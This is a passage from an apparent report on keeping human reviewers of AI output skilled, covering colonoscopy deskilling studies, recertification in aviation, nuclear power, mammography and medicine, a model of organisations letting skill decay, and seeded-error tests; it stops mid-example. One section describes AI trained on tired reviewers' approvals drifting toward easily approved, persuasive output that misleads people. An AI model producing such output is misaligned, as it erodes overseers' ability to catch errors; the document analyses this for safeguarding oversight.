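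The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the true size of the drop is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the 19 doctors improved. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

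But the centres' caseload changed too. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures in the study rose from 795 before the tool arrived to 1,382 after it, counting those with and without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert comments, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors with a fuller schedule may simply have been hurried or tired.

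The patients may also have differed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they could not adjust fully for why patients came, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them.

The procedures with AI in the second period are a further reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate with AI should have been well above the original 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. The researchers suggest that AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, so randomised trials, which compare procedures with and without AI, exaggerate its benefit. That would explain the low rate without AI, but not why doctors with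 AI found no more than they used to find alone. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both rates. The tool may also help less in ordinary practice than in trials, as many observational studies of such tools suggest.

Regression to the mean may also explain some of the drop. Centres that have an unusually good quarter tend to do worse in the next one, and the two centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, one of them by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure, although a moderate change could go undetected with numbers this small.

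### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Two experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite fit this explanation. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. In the other, physicians who read mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

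van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's own title, propose a third account, which they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and give their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the colon or deciding which growths matter. The letter argues that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. It recommends regular periods of work with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

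The difference between these accounts matters to an examiner, because a doctor who has lost the skill will do badly in an unaided test, while one who has merely become less watchful may concentrate for an hour, pass, and go back to waiting for the marks on the screen. The Polish data can't show which happened, because the researchers counted what the doctors found and did not test them. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

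### Follow-up studies

The best follow-up so far found no lasting loss of unaided skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This is easier to record than adenoma detection because it doesn't need a laboratory report.

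| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the inexperienced group's apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest loss, but it is evidence against one as large as the Polish estimate of 31%.

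Still, the two studies tested different conditions. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, so they could come to rely on it and then have to work without it the next day. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once people go back to working without AI. If so, the effect looks more like a habit than a lost skill.

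The Norwegian results also have weaknesses. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Perhaps they never relied on it much, in which case losing access to it would have made little difference.

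A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is also evidence against deskilling. The researchers followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their performance on procedures without AI, according to an editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Doctors who already detected many adenomas improved, while the others stayed about the same. The study covered a single centre, and developers of the AI system were on the research team.

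*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a less reassuring letter about the same data, points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed in ways the matching didn't account for. But the objection applies to any test of reviewers that counts every error equally, because a reviewer could find more misplaced commas and fewer wrong doses and still get the same score.

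*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of early detection, calls the current studies of deskilling inconsistent, which is fair. The studies justify checking whether reviewers keep their unaided skill, but not assuming that a given reviewer has lost it.

### Which skills fade with disuse

Aviation has a longer record, since pilots have worked with autopilots for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested how well airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual flying skills. According to Gan and Gan's summary, pilots in the simulator had kept their ability to control the aircraft better than their ability to do the thinking that manual flight requires.

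A meta-analysis of skill decay in other tasks (Arthur et al., 1998) similarly found that unused skills fade, and that cognitive and accuracy-based skills fade faster than physical ones. This is a concern for reviewers, whose work is almost entirely cognitive and depends on accuracy. Someone who checks legal citations has no physical skill to fall back on, as a pilot does after a year of relying on autopilot.

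Long experience doesn't seem to make up for a lack of recent practice. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots that Gan and Gan also cite, recent practice was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a precision approach by hand than total flight experience was. Pilots who fly less may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the practice made the difference. Even so, years in the profession are probably the wrong basis for a certificate. Aviation and nuclear regulators already require recent practice.

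None of these studies involved people who review AI output. Pilots flying an approach perform a continuous task and get immediate feedback, but reviewers may never learn that they approved a false claim, so they could find it harder to notice a decline in their skill.

### Skill that people never acquire

Trainees face a different problem, because they have no earlier skill to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment on people learning a programming library, a collection of ready-made code, with AI assistance. Gan and Gan report that the experiment found AI assistance can affect what people learn, with outcomes that differed by how they used it. They note that this is evidence about how skill forms. It doesn't estimate how quickly an experienced code reviewer would get worse.

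How people use an AI assistant plausibly affects what they learn, because learning requires some effort of their own. A trainee who asks the AI to explain an error message, predicts what a fix will do and then tries it gets more practice at diagnosis than one who pastes in the message and accepts the fix. Both hand in working code, so their employer may not see the difference until one of them has to find a fault that the AI missed.

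AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compares endoscopists who trained with AI with others who trained conventionally, and reports better quality measures in the AI-trained group's later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so individual talent could easily explain the result. Still, a tool that marks growths could plausibly teach a beginner what they look like. A learner who gets a finished program from a language model has less reason to examine the code.

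Unaided tests matter most for people who enter a profession after AI has become routine. A certifying body can detect an experienced reviewer's decline by comparing today's score with an earlier one. New reviewers have no earlier score, so without a fixed standard, examiners may accept a whole generation's weaker performance as normal.

### Why an organisation may let skill decline

People could keep their skills if employers gave them enough unaided practice. Gan and Gan, one an economist and the other a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explain why a well-run organisation might choose not to. The organisation in their model knows that unused skill fades and bears the full cost of every error it misses, but it lets the skill decline because maintaining it costs more than it appears to be worth.

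A person and an automated checker each supply some evidence about whether an item is faulty. In the model, their combined evidence is the sum of their squared sensitivities (d′²). If the person has a d′² of 3.25 and the checker has one of 2.25, together they have 5.5. At a fixed false-alarm rate, this total determines what share of errors they find.

Suppose reviewers may flag no more than 5% of sound items. In the model, someone without training in the task has a d′² of 0.25. Suppose also that training and practice would add 3. The value of that extra skill depends heavily on the checker:

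| Automated checker | Errors found without the extra skill | Errors found with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 56.3% | 44 points |
| Weak (d′² of 2.25) | 47.5% | 75.8% | 28 points |
| Strong (d′² of 16) | 99.1% | 99.7% | less than 1 point |

The same training would help reviewers catch 44 more errors in every 100 without a checker, but fewer than one more with a strong one. It still slows work by as much, because people practising by hand are slower than the machine. The organisation also values skill as a backup in case the checker fails, but weighs that benefit by how likely failure is. As the checker improves, the everyday benefit of training shrinks and the organisation provides less practice. If the checker then fails, reviewers have only the skill that the organisation thought worth maintaining while the checker worked.

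Gan and Gan then simulate three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each has had a long spell without a failure when its checker stops working:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
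| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In a model whose parameters the researchers chose for illustration, the organisation with the best checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the organisation with the worst. When the checkers first fail, the organisation with the best checker finds only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the other. Both organisations have a checker, so these figures don't show what happens when an organisation introduces one. Because the parameters are illustrative, the figures also don't predict the share of errors a real hospital or software company would find.

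Judged by its own records, the organisation with the best checker has made a good decision. Over a long run that includes checker failures, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the worst checker misses 15.0%. Its misses are concentrated in the periods when the checker is down, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the other organisation misses 23.0%. This matters most where errors are likely to arrive during an outage, for example because the same software update caused the errors and the outage.

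An organisation may keep an even smaller reserve of skill if it bears only part of the harm from missed errors. If the organisation with the intermediate checker bore only 30% of that harm, it would find 23% of errors when the checker first failed, down from 50%. Many employers of reviewers probably bear only part of the harm, because mistakes also hurt patients and customers.

A minimum standard would change the outcome at a moderate cost. If the organisation with the best checker had to be able to find at least half the errors without the checker, its costs would rise by about 15%. The organisation could also tell its reviewers to flag more freely during a failure. If they accepted a false-alarm rate of 20%, up from 5%, they would find 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure without any additional skill.

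### When better tools make skill more valuable

The result holds only if, as the checker improves, a little more human skill catches fewer extra errors. In the model, this is always true if reviewers may wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound items. If the limit is lower, it is still true when the working checker and an untrained person together find at least half of the errors.

People and checking tools can be complements when the limit on false flags is strict and detection is poor. Suppose reviewers may wrongly flag only 1% of sound items and have a weak tool. The threshold for flagging is then so high that most faulty items fall below it. A better tool moves faulty items closer to the threshold, so the evidence that human skill adds carries more of them over it. Human skill therefore becomes more valuable as the tool improves, which gives an organisation a reason to keep more of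 it. With a 1% limit, this holds for detection rates from about 4% to 28%, which few organisations would tolerate for long.

Some AI tools produce results that only an expert can interpret, such as a warning that a drug trial's control group looks unusual. Improving such a tool creates more work for experts, which may keep them in practice.

The model also assumes that human skill adds something while the checker works, which fits most review of AI output, where a person and an automated checker look at the same items. If people mattered only when the checker failed, a better checker would not by itself lower the value of their skill. The model's assumption that somebody notices the failure is more doubtful. In the simulation, the organisation starts to rebuild its skill immediately, which is why the large gap between best and worst shrinks to six points after ten periods. If an AI checker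 misses a new kind of error and nobody notices, the organisation has no reason to start rebuilding.

Nobody has tested the whole mechanism in a real workplace. The software company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its code review to AI, but the study measured the reviews, not the engineers' ability to find errors without AI. Gan and Gan propose a trial that would introduce a checking tool to teams in random order and test each team without it over time.

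### Whether weaker reviewers make the AI worse

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop in which a decline in reviewers' skill also affects the AI. People who supervise AI agents become less able to judge the agents' work, or too tired to try, and approve more of it without proper scrutiny. Developers treat these approvals as evidence of success and train the next version on them. Training then favours output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that a person can skim. This output gives reviewers even less reason to think, so their judgement weakens further.

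The paper argues that this loop exists but does not measure it, and the evidence for its links is uneven. The first link is that routine use of AI weakens judgement, and the colonoscopy results on this are mixed. The paper also cites people's own reports of losing concentration and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how many errors a reviewer finds.

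The second link, from weaker judgement to worse approvals, holds almost by definition for a reviewer who has lost the relevant skill. The third link depends on the developer. Developers train directly on preference raters' verdicts, and they often evaluate agents by completion rates and signals of user disapproval. But a radiologist's approval of one report may never leave the hospital.

Wen and colleagues measured the fourth link most directly, in experiments where training a model on fallible verdicts made people accept more wrong answers. But the evaluators were short of time, which is different from having lost a skill, and the researchers did not run further rounds of training to see whether the problem grew. The last link, from more persuasive output back to weaker reviewers, remains a conjecture.

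There is good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly to AI agents than they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its supervisor has to follow a many-step plan as the agent carries it out. In the paper, this difference is the reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents too, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt at all.

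Developers also increasingly rely on feedback from other AI systems, which reduces the influence of tired human raters. But this removes a check, since an AI judge may share the faults of the system it is judging. Developers who still train on human verdicts can stop raters' errors from feeding into training by first comparing raters' approvals with independently settled verdicts. If a rater has approved many answers with known errors, the developer can leave that rater's other verdicts out of the training data until the rater has rested or practiced more.

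## How other professions retest people, and whether it works

Nuclear power, aviation and medicine depend on skills that people seldom use or that machines have partly taken over. Regulators and professional boards in these fields usually require some recent work, a periodic test, or both. The rules are precise, but there is limited evidence that they preserve performance, partly because a rule that applies to a whole profession leaves no exempt group for comparison.

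### Reactor operators

An American reactor operator's licence, issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is valid at only one plant. *Subpart F—Licenses* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, about a tenth of full-time hours. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a colleague's direction before working independently again. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers, so the operator also catches up on the plant's current condition.

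Nuclear plant operators can't maintain every skill through ordinary shifts, because a well-run plant seldom loses its coolant. They therefore rehearse such events in a requalification programme, which lasts up to two years and then repeats. Every year the standard programme covers startups, shutdowns and emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. Over two years it also covers other faults, including the failure of an automatic system that helps control the nuclear reaction. Operators can practise on a simulator if it closely resembles their own plant. The NRC can also approve a different programme that a plant bases on a systematic analysis of what its operators need to know.

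The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each nuclear reactor operator to take an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. The company that runs the plant normally develops and gives both. The NRC approves the programme, can ask for copies of the tests, and can give its own instead. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training before the operator returns to licensed work. The licence lasts six years, and renewal depends on these test results and the operator's record at work.

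*Training, examination, and proficiency program*, a newer set of rules for commercial plants in the Code of Federal Regulations, drops the fixed number of shifts. Each company instead proposes how its operators will stay proficient, and the NRC approves the plan. This could suit a new type of reactor better, but it also gives a company short of staff a reason to propose as little practice as it can justify. The newer rules are stricter about failure. An operator who fails or misses the examination must stop licensed work until they finish any remedial training and pass a retake. The simulator also has to match the plant's most recent load of fuel, so that operators practise on the reactor as it is now.

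It is hard to tell how well these rules work, because every licensed operator has to follow some version of them and researchers can't easily compare operators who practise with operators who don't. Pass rates are weak evidence because plants train people for the tests. Gan and Gan, who review these rules alongside those in aviation, conclude that no existing evidence isolates how a change in practice affects later performance. The best argument for the rules is indirect. Unused skills fade, and an operator who has forgotten an emergency procedure has no time to relearn it during the emergency.

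### Airline pilots

*Pilot qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an American airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. All of them can be done in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can add manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

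The simulator option matters most for relief pilots on long international flights, who get few chances to land. They routinely regain their landing currency in a simulator, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*. Pilots can practise landings this way when their job no longer gives them the chance, but a pilot who qualifies in a simulator may not have landed a real aircraft recently.

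Pilots also qualify by aircraft type. According to CustomsMobile's *Title 14*, a copy of the federal aviation rules from May 2025, a pilot changing to a new type trains for it, passes a test, and then has 120 days to complete 100 hours of airline flying in it, with some room for extensions. Even after passing, a co-pilot with less than 100 hours in the type must usually leave takeoffs and landings to the captain in difficult conditions, such as poor visibility or a strong crosswind. One of the two pilots must normally have at least 75 hours in the type. Shorter "differences training" can be enough when the new aircraft is only a variation of a familiar type.

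Airline captains must pass a proficiency check in their aircraft type every 12 months, and take either another check or an approved simulator course every six months. Other pilots can substitute simulator training for some or all of their checks. Pilots who fail can't fly for the airline until they pass. But an examiner may give extra training during the check and let the pilot repeat a failed manoeuvre, so some passes show only that a pilot can perform the manoeuvre after a reminder, which is easier than performing it without warning in the air.

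### What the pilots' rules leave unmeasured

Three takeoffs and landings are also weak evidence of how well a pilot flies by hand for longer periods. In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no way to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of nine randomly selected airlines, only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, which its managers said its pilots rarely or never encountered.

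The tests had a similar gap, because pilots could use automation for parts of them. A pilot who evaluated candidates for the FAA told the auditors that most turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake. A pass could therefore show that the pilot and the autopilot performed well together. The auditors also cite a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew with only basic instruments. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 that the FAA's standard required, yet 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Airline pilots have to pass regular checks, so the checks evidently did not guarantee this skill. Asking pilots how they usually flew was also a poor substitute for testing it.

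The Inspector General was equally worried about monitoring, in which a pilot watches the automation and the other pilot for mistakes. Monitoring resembles reviewing AI output more closely than manual flying does. A 1994 safety study found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents, yet only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors examined specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it, beyond listening for pilots to call out changes they notice. Industry experts suggested better measures, such as whether a pilot detects a changed autopilot setting or a drift from the flight path. The FAA agreed to write guidance on monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training.

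Even a demanding check can become too familiar. In a 2013 NASA study, pilots faced abnormal events both in the scripted form common in airline training and in less predictable circumstances. The study found that responses pilots had practised in training might not carry over to real flights. A candidate who knows that the engine will fail on the next takeoff doesn't have to notice that something is wrong, which is the hardest part.

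The rules have improved since that audit, and airlines now have to train pilots in manually flown departures and arrivals, slow flight and recovery from stalls. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not binding on airlines, recommends regular manual flying on ordinary flights. It warns that well-known, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and suggests adding unexpected ones. In one example, the pilot flies an approach by hand from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or the usual guidance.

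The same guidance advises airlines against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. The FAA evidently doesn't consider the right amount of manual practice settled. The best evidence for recent-practice rules is the study of 126 pilots described earlier. Gan and Gan cite another simulator study, by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), which also linked manual handling to recent flying. These studies support having a rule, but didn't test whether three landings are enough or whether 90 days is the right interval.

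### Mammogram readers

American physicians who read mammograms have to read a minimum number of them, but federal rules don't require them to retake an examination. Under 21 CFR 900.12, which implements the Mammography Quality Standards Act, they must have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months. A physician who falls short has to read 240 under supervision, or enough to bring the total to 960 if that is fewer. Physicians also need 15 hours of continuing education every three years.

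Physicians must complete eight hours of training in a new mammography technology before reading its images independently. This rule covered the change from film to digital images and later the introduction of tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. Like a pilot's type rating, the requirement applies when the technology changes rather than on a fixed schedule. The rule doesn't require a test of whether physicians can find cancers in the new images.

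Buist and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States*, studied 120 radiologists and nearly 784,000 screening mammograms. Radiologists who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms but found a similar share of the cancers. The study was observational, so practice may not be the cause; clinics may give more work to radiologists who are already good at it.

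In its guidance, the UK's National Health Service (NHS) has long expected breast screening readers to read about 5,000 cases a year, roughly ten times the American minimum. Readers also take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that sends them sets of 60 difficult cases. They mark anything suspicious and decide whether they would call the woman back for more tests. They then see how their answers compare with the known outcomes and with other readers' answers. The organisers can identify readers with unusually low scores, so that those readers' screening services can look into the reasons and offer support.

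PERFORMS gives readers prompt feedback on many cancers, which their daily work can't. But the sets contain far more cancers than a screening queue does, and readers know they are taking a test. Studies of such test sets disagree about how well the results predict everyday performance. Rutter and Taplin (2000), in *Assessing mammographers' accuracy*, found only a weak relationship between the two, while Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a closer one with more recent cases. Test sets are probably better at showing which kinds of cancer a reader tends to miss than at estimating how many they miss at work.

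### Airport screeners

Airports can test screeners while they work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. This measures performance under ordinary conditions, with the usual queue and fatigue. Immediately afterward, screeners who flagged the bag see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who cleared it see what they missed.

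The projected threats also make targets less rare, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare ones. Laboratory evidence in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* supports this: Wolfe and colleagues (2007) reduced misses by giving people short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback. In *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of x-ray screeners*, Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) used projected threats to measure airport screeners' detection at work, and report that it improved with computer training that adapts to each screener's weaknesses. That is good evidence that practice with many threat images helps, but it is less clear how much the projections help on their own.

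Reliable scores for individual screeners require a lot of data. Suppose a screener sees 20 projected threats in a month and catches 16. The score is 80%, but the screener's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 90%. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) therefore recommend combining results over longer periods and using a large, varied library of images. With a small library, screeners may learn to recognise the pictures instead of the threats.

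Projection also covers only one part of the job. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport security in 67 of 70 tests. Some of these tests depended on body searches, so the result isn't a fair measure of X-ray screening. But a screener can score very well on projection and still work at a checkpoint that lets most weapons through.

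Regulation (EU) 2015/1998 adds a formal test, requiring people who operate X-ray equipment to recertify at least every three years. They must also train regularly in recognising threat images, though threat images projected during their normal work can sometimes replace this training. Screeners who don't recertify within a reasonable time lose their authorisation to do the job.

### Physicians and the dispute over recertification

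Until 1990, most American specialists in internal medicine received lifetime certificates. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) then began issuing ten-year certificates, which physicians had to pass an examination to renew. Physicians with lifetime certificates kept them. The examination took most of a day, and many physicians complained that it tested facts they could look up or conditions they never treated.

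Criticism grew after the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) added more requirements in 2014. The following year its chief executive apologised, and the board suspended several of the requirements. The American Board of Anesthesiology had meanwhile begun trying short sets of online questions, and other boards later followed. In 2022 ABIM introduced its own version, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which offers 30 questions a quarter for five years. Physicians have four minutes for each question, may consult reference works, and learn the correct answer immediately. They can still choose the long examination instead.

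Unlike an examination every ten years, frequent questions can cover new treatments soon after they appear, and they expose gaps in a doctor's knowledge within months. They also test something closer to ordinary practice, in which a doctor can look things up. But they measure knowledge, so a doctor may answer every question about a disease correctly and still fail to recognise it in a patient who came in about something else.

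The best studies of whether recertification helps patients compare physicians who must renew their certificates with physicians whose certificates are permanent. In *Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement and Ambulatory Care–Sensitive Hospitalizations and Health Care Costs*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014) compared the Medicare patients of physicians who certified in 1989, and never had to renew, with those of otherwise similar physicians who certified in 1991 and had to. The requirement made no significant difference to hospital admissions that good routine care might have prevented. Costs grew slightly less among patients whose physicians had to renew, by about 2.5% of the average cost. Hayes and colleagues (2014) compared physicians with permanent and time-limited certificates in the US veterans' health system and found no significant difference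 on any of ten measures of care.

A later study was more favourable. Gray and colleagues (2018) compared physicians about 20 years after their first certification and found that those who had stayed certified did better on five of six measures, such as whether patients with diabetes received the recommended tests. This comparison is weaker, because conscientious physicians may be more likely both to renew their certificates and to order the tests. Several of the researchers also worked for ABIM, which has an interest in the result.

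Critics argue that this is too little evidence to justify the programme's cost. *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* (Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi, 2015) estimated that the version then in force would cost an average internist $23,607 over ten years, mostly in the value of the physician's time. Some critics founded a rival board, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, which requires continuing education but no renewal examination.

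The boards reply that physicians would spend much of this time studying anyway, and that the public expects someone to check on them. They can also cite *Systematic Review* (2005), in which Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai found that most studies linked more years in practice to worse performance on at least some measures. That is a good reason to check on experienced physicians, but it doesn't show that a particular examination helps them. The critics are right that nobody has yet shown that the ten-year examination greatly benefits patients. The newer questions may do better, but it is too early to tell, because the physicians who started in 2022 are only now finishing their first five years.

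### Examination markers

Exam boards in England recalibrate their markers every time students sit an exam. Senior examiners first agree on the correct marks for a selection of real scripts. Each marker must then mark some of these scripts and come close enough to the agreed marks before marking any others. During marking, the software adds more scripts with agreed marks to the marker's queue without identifying them. If a marker drifts too far from the agreed marks, a supervisor can stop their marking, give feedback, and have other examiners re-mark the affected scripts.

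This system catches markers who are accurate on Monday but too generous by Friday, which an annual test would miss. It also lets the board correct the marks before students receive them. But it works much better in some subjects than in others. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used the hidden scripts to estimate the probability that a candidate would receive the grade senior examiners considered correct. Its estimates in *Marking consistency metrics* (2018) were 96% for a qualification in mathematics and 52% for one in English language and literature. Competent markers can disagree about an essay, and recalibration can't entirely remove that disagreement.

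There is less evidence that the preparation itself makes markers more accurate. *What makes marking reliable?* (Baird, Greatorex and Bell, 2004) tested parts of the process in experiments and found little sign that discussing the mark scheme at a meeting improved reliability. The hidden scripts may therefore help mainly because the board can see whose marking it needs to correct.

| Profession | Trigger | Test | Practice minimum | Consequence of failure | Evidence that it preserves performance |
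|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators (US) | Fixed dates, or a lapse in practice | Operating test every year, written examination every two | 56 or 60 hours a quarter | Possible retraining before return to duty; under newer rules, removal until a retake is passed | Weak, with no comparison group |
| Airline pilots (US) | Fixed dates, a lapse in practice, or a new aircraft type | Proficiency checks | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | No airline flying until the pilot passes | Moderate for recent practice, weak for the exact rule |
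| Mammogram readers (US) | A lapse in practice or a new technology | None | 960 mammograms in 24 months | Supervised reading after a lapse | Moderate for fewer false alarms, weak for finding more cancers |
| Mammogram readers (UK) | Regular rounds of test cases | PERFORMS | About 5,000 cases a year | Follow-up and support | Mixed |
| Airport screeners (EU) | At least every three years, with training in between | Recognition of threat images | Regular image training | Loss of authorisation | Moderate for image training, weak for the whole checkpoint |
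| Internists (US) | Questions every quarter, or a ten-year examination | Medical knowledge | None | Loss of certification if not remedied | Mixed for the old examination, too early for the new questions |
| Examination markers (England) | Every round of examinations, and drift during marking | Scripts with agreed marks | None | Marking stops and others may re-mark the scripts | Good for detecting drift, weak for improving skill |

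## Building a test from cases with known answers

English exam boards can recalibrate their markers because senior examiners have already agreed on the marks for some scripts. To test reviewers of AI output, a certifying body would likewise need adjudicated cases, items whose correct verdict somebody has settled independently of the test-taker. The obvious source is the AI's own mistakes, but a good model makes few.

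If a share p of a model's outputs contains an error, people have to review about n/p outputs to find n errors. To collect 100 errors, they need 1,000 reviews at 10% prevalence, 10,000 at 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%. At twenty minutes per review, 100,000 reviews take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 18 years of full-time work for one person, and the developer will probably have replaced the model long before then. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, the work doubles, and the finished test contains only errors they could notice.

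### Where the right answer can come from

The quickest way around the shortage of cases with known answers is to plant errors, called seeded errors, in material that other people have already verified. The test writer knows the answers because he or she created the faults. Most of the work is in verifying the original, which can then be reused with different errors. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), an untested framework for teams that work with AI, recommends planting errors to measure reviewers' detection rates, but concedes that this may be the first practice teams drop under pressure. The answer key can be wrong if a planted change is harmless or if the original contains faults that nobody planted. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which automated systems searched real open-source software for 63 planted vulnerabilities. They found 54, along with 18 genuine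 flaws that nobody had known about.

Sometimes later events reveal an error. A patient returns with a haemorrhage that was visible on the earlier scan, or a customer reports a bug in code that a reviewer approved. These are real errors, and organisations often record them anyway, so the main difficulties are tracing each one back to the original output and waiting for it to surface. Hindsight can also make the answer key wrong. A cancer that doctors find a year later may not have been visible on the original scan, in which case the reader was right to pass it. An item that nobody has complained about may also be faulty, so outcomes identify faulty items more reliably than sound ones.

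For some work, a computer can settle the answer by running tests on code or checking every step of a formal mathematical proof. Once somebody has written the tests or the formal statement, each further item takes little extra work. But these checks only show whether the work meets a stated requirement, and Ghanem points out that a product can perfectly satisfy a wrong requirement and still do harm. Such items also have limited value in an examination, because an employer could run the same checks at work and would need reviewers mainly for what the checks don't cover.

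That leaves panels of experts, who judge each item separately and then discuss their disagreements. Panels can cover almost any subject, but they are expensive. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a coding benchmark audit in which five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks, a total of 1,430 reviews. A panel can also be unanimously wrong, especially if its members have all seen the same AI's answer. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a controlled study in which AI suggestions pulled crowd workers' labels towards the AI's answer. The workers became more confident but no faster, and the AI then scored better against the labels it had influenced. OpenAI's engineers avoided this by judging each task themselves before they saw the automated analysis.

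### A seeded case from start to finish

Suppose a certifying body wants to test people who check AI-written data analyses. The test writer starts with an analysis that predicts which hospital patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Two statisticians have rerun it from the raw data and found no errors. The analysis fits a statistical model to 80% of the patients and tests it on the other 20%. Many patients have several admissions on record, so the code keeps all of a patient's admissions in the same group.

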